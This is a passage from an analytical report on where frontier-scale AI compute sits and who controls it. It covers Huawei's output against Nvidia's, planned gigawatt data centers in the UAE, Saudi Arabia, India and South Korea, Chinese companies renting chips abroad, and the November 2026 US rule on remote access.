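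| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% of 2026 output |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% of 2028 output |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% of 2028 output |
| 2030, fast expansion of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of *2028* output |

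Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale in the third row implausible, because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

China's shortage of HBM should ease as CXMT, its largest memory manufacturer, expands. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and in Epoch AI's median forecast the ratio falls to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times what Huawei gets. Together, these ratios imply that Nvidia's memory supports about 200 times as much computing as Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, so Huawei has to use larger packages and more chips instead. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits vertically in its AI chips from 2030, two years after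 Nvidia expects to do so.

The 1% estimate for 2028 probably understates what Huawei will make. It leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with other kinds of memory, which account for most of Huawei's output this year. It also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, to which Epoch AI assigns 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. But the comparison omits Google's TPUs and other non-Nvidia chips on the American side, so correcting for all of these would not necessarily narrow the gap between the countries.

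Other forecasts differ mostly in tone. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports that the brokerage Bernstein thinks Chinese supply could pass domestic demand by 2028. That conflicts with CFR's expectation of a worsening shortage, but not necessarily with Epoch AI's estimates, because China could meet its own demand and still make only a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

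### One dominant host or two

On these figures, there will probably be one dominant host, not two. The United States is far ahead of China, and the remaining countries together have nearly twice as much compute as China. If China had to rely on its own chips, its share would probably fall. Even now, Malaysia has a known site that meets the 10% moving threshold and China does not.

The threshold will also become harder for China to meet. If the largest American site grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it would have about 9 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the 10% threshold would be about 920,000. China would need to put at a single site almost all the chips that Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM, or a large part of China's existing stock.

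Defenders of the two-country view can reply that China could choose to concentrate its chips. About a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for a site at today's 10% threshold, and 84% would be enough for a site half the size of Colossus 2. A government that made a frontier run a national priority might accept leaving fewer chips for other users. There is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's compute as fragmented among many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder.

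Large-scale imports could change China's position fastest. CFR estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so buying that many would roughly double China's present stock. Although the January 2026 rule created a legal route for sales, Nvidia has said it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chinese policy is an obstacle as well as American policy, since Beijing wants domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand.

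Without imports, China would need much more HBM and better chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced machines until after 2030. The LessWrong commenter thinks China could overtake the United States after that date if it masters those machines while American companies run short of power. Both countries could then be full hosts, but not by 2030.

China would also have to show that its chips can complete a frontier training run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's average for 2026, the cluster had about 30,000 H100e, or 2% of Colossus 2's compute. Success at that size would be a real advance on DeepSeek's failed attempt, but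 it would not show that Huawei's hardware and software can handle a run many times larger.

Some impressive figures are weak evidence that China is a full host. Huawei plans to ship a system in late 2026 that links 8,192 chips, far more than the 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Each chip is equal to about half an H100e, so the system has roughly 4,000 H100e, and a frontier run would need a great many such systems. Epoch AI cites a report that Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed the plan. China also would not become a full host by adding chips at many small sites or renting them in Malaysia.

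China's position is much more secure under a fixed threshold. Horinger already has enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, and Huawei can add more with its own chips. A treaty that caps training runs at that level would have to include China even if its share of world compute fell to 2%.

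## The case that capacity will spread to many states

At least eight countries besides the United States and China have announced AI data centers of a gigawatt or more: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France and Portugal. For comparison, Colossus 2 has about 1.25 gigawatts of IT power. If these sites open, far more than two states could host frontier-scale compute, even if the United States keeps most of the world's total.

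People who expect capacity to spread to many states argue that governments want AI capacity that nobody abroad can cut off, that developers will build wherever they can get land and electricity, and that energy-rich states have the money to attract them.

### Why governments and companies want new sites

Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, regards compute as the foundation of digital sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. In the same article, Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford researcher who has mapped cloud companies' AI data centers, warns that countries with computing power could gain influence comparable to that of oil producers. The compute forecast of Europe 2031, a scenario that builds on AI 2027, argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to restrict a region's access to AI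 models if it has a meaningful share of the world's compute.

Politicians and their advisers talk in similar terms. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called the AI race "a silent war at the national level" at a groundbreaking in November, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). Sudhanshu Chawla of the Boston Consulting Group describes India's goal as "owning the compute layer" beneath the digital services it uses, in Mint's *The great compute buildout*.

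A country with its own data center still depends on other countries if its chips come from abroad. To get Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE still gains the physical control that any state has over a data center it hosts.

Developers are mainly looking for electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) argues that power is replacing chips as the main bottleneck. New AI campuses in the United States can wait years for power, and the research firm TrendForce estimates that by 2030 data centers worldwide could need over 250 GW more than grids can supply. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so they can move faster.

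The UAE doesn't have power to spare yet. It used about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, including about 3 TWh for data centers. One gigawatt of computing at full load would use almost 9 TWh a year, and five gigawatts would add a quarter to national consumption. The government is therefore building supply, including a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant financed at $980 million. Each costs much less than the first computing cluster at the Abu Dhabi site, which costs $30 billion. This suggests that developers care more about getting power soon than about its price.

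France makes a similar offer with nuclear power. Latitude Media reported that President Emmanuel Macron contrasted nuclear power with American drilling at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, telling investors "plug, baby, plug".

Gulf states can also help finance sites in other countries. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and in a planned 1 GW campus in France. At home, the UAE hopes to develop a new export industry to follow oil. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, presents AI services as a possible export in EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

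The US government has promoted some of this spread. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi as the largest such deployment outside the United States. OpenAI says it is working with the UAE to achieve the country's AI vision. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and Nvidia and Google are supporting data centers in Africa. These companies would profit from more buyers or more capacity, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the sites will open, and signed orders and construction are better evidence.

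### The Gulf states

The UAE has the largest single plan, a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi led by G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. G42 is building the first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, while the other 4 GW are only planned. Construction began in 2025, and the partners expect the first 200 MW in 2026, although The National reports that it is unclear how far the work has progressed.

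Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. Serving those models is inference, but the same chips could probably train models too if a single network connects them.

The UAE may also split its planned 5 GW campus into several smaller sites. Officials have been considering this since Iran's attacks on the region, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. The planned total could stay at 5 GW, but the largest site might have only 1 GW, so a split could affect the count of host states as much as a cancellation would.

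Saudi Arabia is working through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and the oil company Aramco. Humain plans about 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The chip order in that headline is much smaller, at 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), about 6,000 B300s drawing 14 MW are due in late 2026, and 70 MW of newer chips are due from mid-2027, with 50 MW of those going to an unnamed American client. If a B300 roughly matches a B200, the first delivery comes to roughly 15,000 H100e, or 1% of Colossus 2.

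The largest Saudi site is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. Humain and its partner DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt will own and operate the campus. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW, starting in the last quarter of 2027.

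The Saudi state is also lending money. In November its National Infrastructure Fund agreed to finance GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW, and substations and grid connections for up to 1 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The grid connections could thus support up to forty times as much computing as the financed GPUs provide. The fund hopes private investors will pay for the rest.

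Humain's existing business is mostly cloud services. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that its Nvidia systems handle work for Saudi government bodies and companies, that a system of AMD chips is live, and that Adobe is moving some data captioning onto Qualcomm chips there. None of these uses requires a frontier-scale cluster.

### India and South Korea

India had nearly 1.8 GW of data centers operating by mid-2026. This figure includes ordinary storage and web services, so it is a poor measure of India's capacity to train models.

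Google's hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, is a better guide. Google is investing $15 billion in three campuses with a combined capacity of about 1 GW, so the largest may be well below 1 GW. Construction began in April 2026, according to Mint's *Google, AdaniConneX's data centres to use air cooling*. Google's partner AdaniConneX aims to have the first phase ready in December 2028.

Indian governments have offered foreign cloud companies generous terms. The state of Andhra Pradesh gave Google discounted land and ten years of preferential rates for water and electricity, according to UA.News' *Google and Adani build $15bn AI hub in India*, which summarizes a CBC report. The national budget added a tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers.

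India's own conglomerates have promised even more. Gautam Adani plans to invest $100 billion by 2035 and Mukesh Ambani $110 billion over seven years, according to Financial Express' *How India's financial sector is powering a 12 GW data center expansion*. Ambani's company, Reliance, plans a gigawatt-scale site at Jamnagar in Gujarat, and Nvidia is to supply chips for it. So far, Reliance has firmly committed to only 168 MW there, which it will build for Meta by mid-2028 with an option to expand, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). Meta will lease the capacity for its global infrastructure.

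South Korea's government wants 18.4 GW of AI data centers by 2035, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea targets over 18GW of data centre capacity under AI mega-project*. The first gigawatt-scale site to start construction under this plan is in Donghae, on the east coast, where the conglomerate GS broke ground on November 28 for the first half of a 2.4 GW campus. Korea JoongAng Daily's *GS breaks ground on 30 trillion won AI data center in Donghae* reports that GS has construction permits and has completed a grid impact assessment. The first 100 MW should be ready in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the first 1.2 GW by 2029.

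The buildings for both halves will cost about 30 trillion won ($22.5 billion). GPUs, memory and other equipment could bring the total to 120 trillion won, about three-quarters of it for equipment. GS has not yet named its tenants or its power supply, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). Lee hopes the site will attract early investment from global companies. Until a company commits to the equipment, Donghae remains mainly a building plan.

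SK, another conglomerate, is building a second Korean site in Ulsan with Amazon Web Services, already a large customer for chips. SK expects to open the site in the second half of 2027, reach 103 MW by 2029 and later add nearly 900 MW, according to Soha's *Hàn Quốc đầu tư hàng tỷ USD vào trung tâm dữ liệu*. The largest and least certain of the three plans is a 3 GW data center in the southwest, which the investment firm Fir Hills announced in February 2025 without an official plan for powering it.

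### Announced capacity by country

The table lists the largest announced site in each country. For Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Japan, the sizes come from the Europe 2031 forecast, which does not give owners, chip suppliers or construction progress for individual sites. A dash means that a detail is missing, not that construction has yet to begin.

| Country or program | Largest announced site | Operating or under construction | Owner or builder | Chips | Stated purpose |
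|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW under construction | G42, with OpenAI and others | Nvidia | AI services at home and for export |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW, Oxagon | 0.1 GW under construction | DataVolt, with Humain | Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm supply Humain | Cloud services at home and for export |
| India | 3 GW | Visakhapatnam (1 GW over three campuses) under construction | Google, with AdaniConneX | – | Google's AI and cloud services |
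| South Korea | 3 GW, southwest | 1.2 GW at Donghae and 0.1 GW at Ulsan under construction | GS (Donghae); SK and Amazon (Ulsan) | – | Attracting global AI companies |
| Canada | 2.4 GW | – | – | – | – |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW | – | – | – | – |
| Malaysia | Several hundred MW | 0.47 GW at Nusajaya operating (partly projected) | DayOne | Nvidia | – |
| France | 1 GW | – | Fluidstack | Nvidia | AI supercomputer, with Mistral as user |
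| EU gigafactories | No size; €20 billion | – | Public and private | – | Large AI computing sites |
| United Kingdom | Over 0.5 GW | – | – | – | – |
| Norway | Over 0.5 GW | 0.04 GW operating | CoreWeave (operating site) | Nvidia | Renting out chips |
| Japan | Several hundred MW | – | – | – | – |
| Australia | Several hundred MW | 0.04 GW operating (partly projected) | – | – | – |

The Europe 2031 forecast counts almost 24 GW of announced capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. That is more than it expects all of Europe to have in 2031, but it still puts most of the world's compute in the United States.

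France leads the European plans. Epoch AI's clusters dataset lists a 1 GW campus there, due in 2028, with about 500,000 Nvidia chips and the French developer Mistral as its user. The entry draws on two announcements, one for a supercomputer by the cloud company Fluidstack and one for a campus financed by France and the UAE, so it is unclear whether France has one such project or two. Sesterce, another cloud company, plans three sites of 250 to 300 MW each. In Portugal, the developer Start Campus had secured power for a 1.2 GW data center by April 2025.

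The EU aims to raise €20 billion to build several "AI gigafactories". At the price CSIS used, that would buy the chips for only one site a little over half the size of Colossus 2, with little left for buildings or power.

Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted large sites without being rich. A middle-income country with land, power and quick permits can compete with Germany or Japan for a foreign-funded campus.

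Poorer regions have much less capacity. The Europe 2031 forecast lists no gigawatt projects in Africa, Central Asia or Latin America outside Brazil. Cassava Technologies plans five data centers in Africa with support from Nvidia and Google, but estimates that they will meet only a fraction of the continent's needs. The Decoder describes Kenyan start-ups that work at night because renting chips abroad is cheaper then, and an Argentine computer scientist who does AI research on outdated chips in a converted classroom.

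Huawei is trying to install its chips in existing African data centers, and Koné says African buyers will deal with any supplier who can deliver. China could therefore give some countries a way around American export rules. But it could not supply many large sites soon, because Huawei's entire output in 2026 equals only about 60% of the compute at Colossus 2.

### What a "sovereign" program can train

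Governments and companies use "sovereign" to mean several things. One is a public computer for national researchers, like the scientific supercomputers that Germany, Japan and France have run for decades. The state pays for the machine, and many research projects share it. With 5,000 H100e, such a computer would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at the 8-bit rate and 40% utilization, and nobody else could use it during that time. It can train useful smaller models, but a frontier run would be impractical.

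A subsidized national cloud, in which the state helps pay for chips that local agencies and companies rent, is usually larger. Saudi Arabia's Humain is an example. If the 25 MW that the infrastructure fund is financing go to B300s, Humain could install nearly 11,000 of them, or about 27,000 H100e. Linked together, these chips could complete the same run in under two months. But they would provide less than 2% of the compute at Colossus 2, and Humain would have to turn away paying customers during the run. The EU's gigafactories would probably fall between a public computer and a national cloud, depending on who gets to use them.

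The largest national programs are foreign companies' campuses that governments present as national projects. Google's hub in Visakhapatnam, the capacity for Meta at Jamnagar and the Amazon site in Ulsan all appear in speeches about national AI leadership, though an American company will be the main user or a partner at each. Stargate UAE has an Emirati builder, but Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its user. These campuses have the best chance of hosting a frontier run because their users can afford the chips and know how to train models. For the same reason, host governments have the least control over how the chips are used from day to day.

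Most countries in the table could pass a low fixed threshold. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 14 MW of IT power, so a single 100 MW building would be more than enough. If all its power went to computing equipment, the building would also hold about 118,000 H100e, above the fixed threshold of 100,000. Announcements often don't say whether a power figure includes cooling. If it does, the building would hold between 79,000 and 99,000 H100e with today's chips, though chips installed in 2028 should do more per watt.

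Under a moving threshold, only the UAE is close to joining the United States and Malaysia as a host. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would provide about 237,000 H100e, or 16% of Colossus 2's compute. Even if a third of the power went to cooling and other overhead, its share would be almost 11%, just above the 10% threshold. The UAE would therefore become a host if the building opened today with a full set of modern chips.

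Later projects must meet a higher threshold, about 920,000 H100e at the end of 2028 if the largest American site keeps pace with chip sales. Epoch AI's rough estimate for the 3 GW Korean site, which was due in 2028, assumes 1,700 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, a site would need about 540 MW to meet the threshold. Jamnagar has a commitment for 168 MW by the end of 2028, while Donghae should have 100 MW and Ulsan no more than 103 MW. Oxagon's whole first phase is 360 MW. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would be large enough, but Epoch AI guesses it will be completed in 2029. The gigawatt planned in France would also be large enough if it opened in 2028 as scheduled.

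The case that capacity will spread is strong if a host is any state with enough chips for a training run above a fixed size. It is much weaker if a host must keep up with the leader, because the first phases that companies have started are mostly between 100 and 200 MW.

### How planned sites change the rankings

The United States has a much smaller share of planned capacity than of operating capacity. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* charts both, using Epoch AI's clusters dataset. Its 2030 figures include existing clusters but exclude China, so the table also excludes China from the 2025 figures. Amounts are in units of 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 units are about a million H100s.

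| | Operating, July 2025 | Operating and planned to 2030 | The same, without the two largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,401 (83%) | 40,867 (54%) | 20,867 (58%) |
| European Union | 85 (5%) | 2,603 (3%) | 2,603 (7%) |
| Rest of the world, without China | 197 (12%) | 32,300 (43%) | 12,300 (34%) |

On these figures, the American share falls from 83% to 54%, while the share of other countries outside the EU rises from 12% to 43%. The size of the shift depends heavily on two sites. In its dataset, Epoch AI lists 20,000 units for the Abu Dhabi campus and another 20,000 for a $200 billion Meta campus that it describes as a rumor and marks as "unlikely". The size and timing of the jumps in the Federal Reserve's series indicate that both are included. Removing only the Abu Dhabi campus would raise the American share in 2030 to 73%, while removing only the Meta campus would lower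 it to 37%.

The totals also seem to count some chips twice. Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE separately at 2,500 units, although it is part of the 5 GW campus, and the Federal Reserve adds up every entry. About 2,300 of the 2,603 units in the European total come from two companies' plans in France, Fluidstack's campus and Sesterce's three sites, so the chart is weak evidence that capacity will spread across the EU.

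The estimates for individual sites are rough as well. Epoch AI puts the 3 GW Korean site, Meta's 2.26 GW Louisiana campus and the 1.5 GW Oxagon campus at about 5.1 million H100e each. Some of the difference in computing per watt comes from the assumed opening dates, since later chips are more efficient, but Epoch AI calls those dates guesses too.

The chart combines all countries outside the United States and the EU, so it can't show how many states would be hosts. We can count them from the dataset if we take the plans at face value and ignore their different dates. Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million H100e, which makes the 10% threshold 2 million. The UAE, the United States, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have planned sites above that. At a 50% threshold, or 10 million, the UAE would be the only confirmed host, because the only American entry that large is the Meta rumor.

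Removing the two largest entries leaves the biggest sites at 5.1 million H100e and lowers the 10% threshold to 510,000. The UAE would still qualify with Stargate UAE, and France and India would join it with planned sites of 1.3 million and 1.1 million. Malaysia would qualify with the 584,000 it is already projected to have. The number of hosts would rise from four to seven, even though the world would have less planned compute.

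## The case that owners, users and suppliers matter more than hosts

The largest known AI site outside the United States, DayOne Nusajaya, is in Malaysia, but its tenants are probably Chinese and its chips are American designs. Stargate UAE will have an Emirati builder, an American user and American chips. If such arrangements are typical, a map of host states is a misleading guide to who controls the chips. A dozen countries could host chips while a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, kept control of nearly all the chips.

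### Whose soil, whose company, whose chips

Researchers at Oxford and Aalto University divide control over AI compute into three levels: how much compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centers' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. Their paper on "compute sovereignty", whose abstract a Chinese website reposted as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market.

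Far more countries have AI chips than have domestic cloud companies to run them. The census behind the paper found AI chips in 33 countries. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had domestic cloud companies operating AI data centers at home. More countries may have such companies, because the census leaves out smaller local providers.

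Chip suppliers are even more concentrated. Most of the chips in the census came from Nvidia, so customers can avoid American cloud companies by using a European provider such as OVHcloud but still depend on American chips. Only the United States and China have both their own cloud companies and major chip designers. Even the United States depends on Taiwan, where factories make the vast majority of the chips.

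Few governments could end their dependence on foreign suppliers soon. Brookings (2026) finds choke points at every layer of the industry, from minerals and energy to models and talent. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies and diversifies its suppliers instead of trying to make everything itself.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total and nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Almost 4 million of Google's H100e came from its own TPUs.

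To get these shares, Epoch AI starts with its estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. It then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centers. This method can include chips at sites that nobody has found, but it doesn't show where each owner's chips are. It also treats all mainland Chinese buyers as one group and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

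The hyperscalers' 71% is close to the 72% of AI compute estimated from customs data to be in the United States, but this is a coincidence because the first figure is based on who owns the chips and the second on where they are.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) describes its subject as "ownership, not usage", because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. A ranking of owners would put both developers near the bottom, although they train some of the most advanced models.

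Owners still decide whom to serve. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, a Chinese internet company, in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern. Oracle's control over Tencent's access to the chips thus also gave the US government influence over that access.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

A government can claim legal authority over a data center because of its location (the territorial principle) or because of the nationality of the company that runs it (the nationality principle). An Amazon data center in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, but the US government can also give orders to Amazon because it is a US company.

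*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far American authority extends through such companies. It counts 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, based on a search of 193 countries up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of these projects, but those accounted for 48% of the total investment, which the paper uses as a proxy for computing capacity.

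| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% |

If we leave out the investment with no known operator, the American share is about 75% in both columns. The Chinese share is probably an underestimate, because few Chinese projects publish their costs.

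The researchers combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the US government a possible legal claim to 76% of world capacity. For AI they get 80%. The 54% comes from a survey of large cloud data centers in general, so the customs estimate is a better starting point for AI chips. The customs estimate puts 72% of AI compute in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, the total is about 82%.

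Richardson and colleagues caution that control requires more than a legal claim. A government also needs the means to enforce its orders, and the company's cooperation. For example, American and Malaysian law could require Amazon to do opposite things, and Amazon's staff in Malaysia could go to prison for obeying the American government.

American suppliers reach further than American operators. In every AI project for which the researchers could identify the GPUs, at least some were American designs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now market products to governments as a way to gain more sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

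### What Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, US authorities did not stop Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips from renting them in other countries. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100e, nearly half as much as Huawei has at Horinger. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

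ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute is rented, as is a third (about 1.2 million H100e) of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The share is higher in the second estimate because it counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which excludes a larger share of the chips made in China than of the rented ones. The 1.2 million is roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

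Most of this capacity seems to be in the Malaysian state of Johor. Three sites there, DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses and Bridge Data Centres' MY06, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The tenants' identities are partly guesswork. For example, DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

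These rentals change which countries count as having frontier compute. At the 10% moving threshold, the known host states are the United States and Malaysia. If Chinese companies can use a little over a quarter of Nusajaya as a single cluster, China passes the same threshold as a user. Counting by user would then give the United States and China, and Malaysia would drop out unless its own companies rented a similar amount.

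### Why estimates of rented capacity differ

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter export controls, also estimates how much compute Chinese companies rent. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports the institute's figures for 2026 and 2027, which the table compares with two estimates by ChinaTalk. A tilde marks a number calculated from the published share and amount.

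| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | ~1 million | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | ~22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | ~6 million | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, 2027 forecast | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | ~32% |

The three estimates for 2026 nearly agree on how much compute Chinese companies rent but differ on how much is in China itself. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell by almost half in seven months, mainly because its estimate of the total doubled. Some of that increase must come from new chips, but ChinaTalk also changed its model. Subtracting the rented chips leaves about 3.6 million H100e in China on the institute's figures and 4.8 million on ChinaTalk's latest, compared with about 3 million on the customs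 estimate.

China's total compute is hard to estimate. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rentals, and arrived at a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. It attributed the width of the range mainly to smuggling and remote access. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025, about a third of China's compute at the time. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress puts smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's supply in 2026. That would be roughly 900,000 H100e.

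A companion article by ChinaTalk worked backward from demand, estimating that China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and training runs need at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. This closely matches the supply-side estimate, but the match is weak confirmation because the total would be 5.6 million if 10% of chips were working and under 1.9 million if 30% were.

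King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute. Rented chips would then make up at least 38% of the combined total. These figures are calculations of what is possible, since cloud companies do not publish how much their Chinese customers use.

The forecast for 2027 seems to predate the American limits on renting compute, because the institute was still calling for such limits. Rented capacity accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China gains in a year in the forecast. ByteDance and Alibaba also wanted to own more chips abroad, and applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have provided roughly as much compute as Chinese companies already rent, but BIS returned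 the applications without acting on them.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

BIS released its rule on rented compute on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It applies to customers headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

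A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that will provide such a customer with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the same measure, on which an H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is only about 760 H100s. At the 8-bit rate and 40% utilization, that many would need more than five years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

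The limit applies to the total across linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 700 chips at each of several connected sites. The rule also covers remote access that an intermediary uses to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data center won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

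The rule covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator needs permission to start using them to serve a restricted customer above the limit. Operators that already had such customers must get licenses by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them. BIS will review applications case by case.

The rule separately requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt from that requirement, but not from the limit on rental. WilmerHale notes that a data center run by an American company also needs a license to serve a large Chinese customer.

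### Whether the rule will work

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that position. A company that loses a large contract would have grounds to challenge the rule in court.

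Another exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance needs many chips to choose videos for its users, so DayOne might claim the exception for a large part of its business. The chips must do nothing else, and systems that generate new content do not qualify. An outsider can't easily tell whether a cluster that ranks videos is also training a language model.

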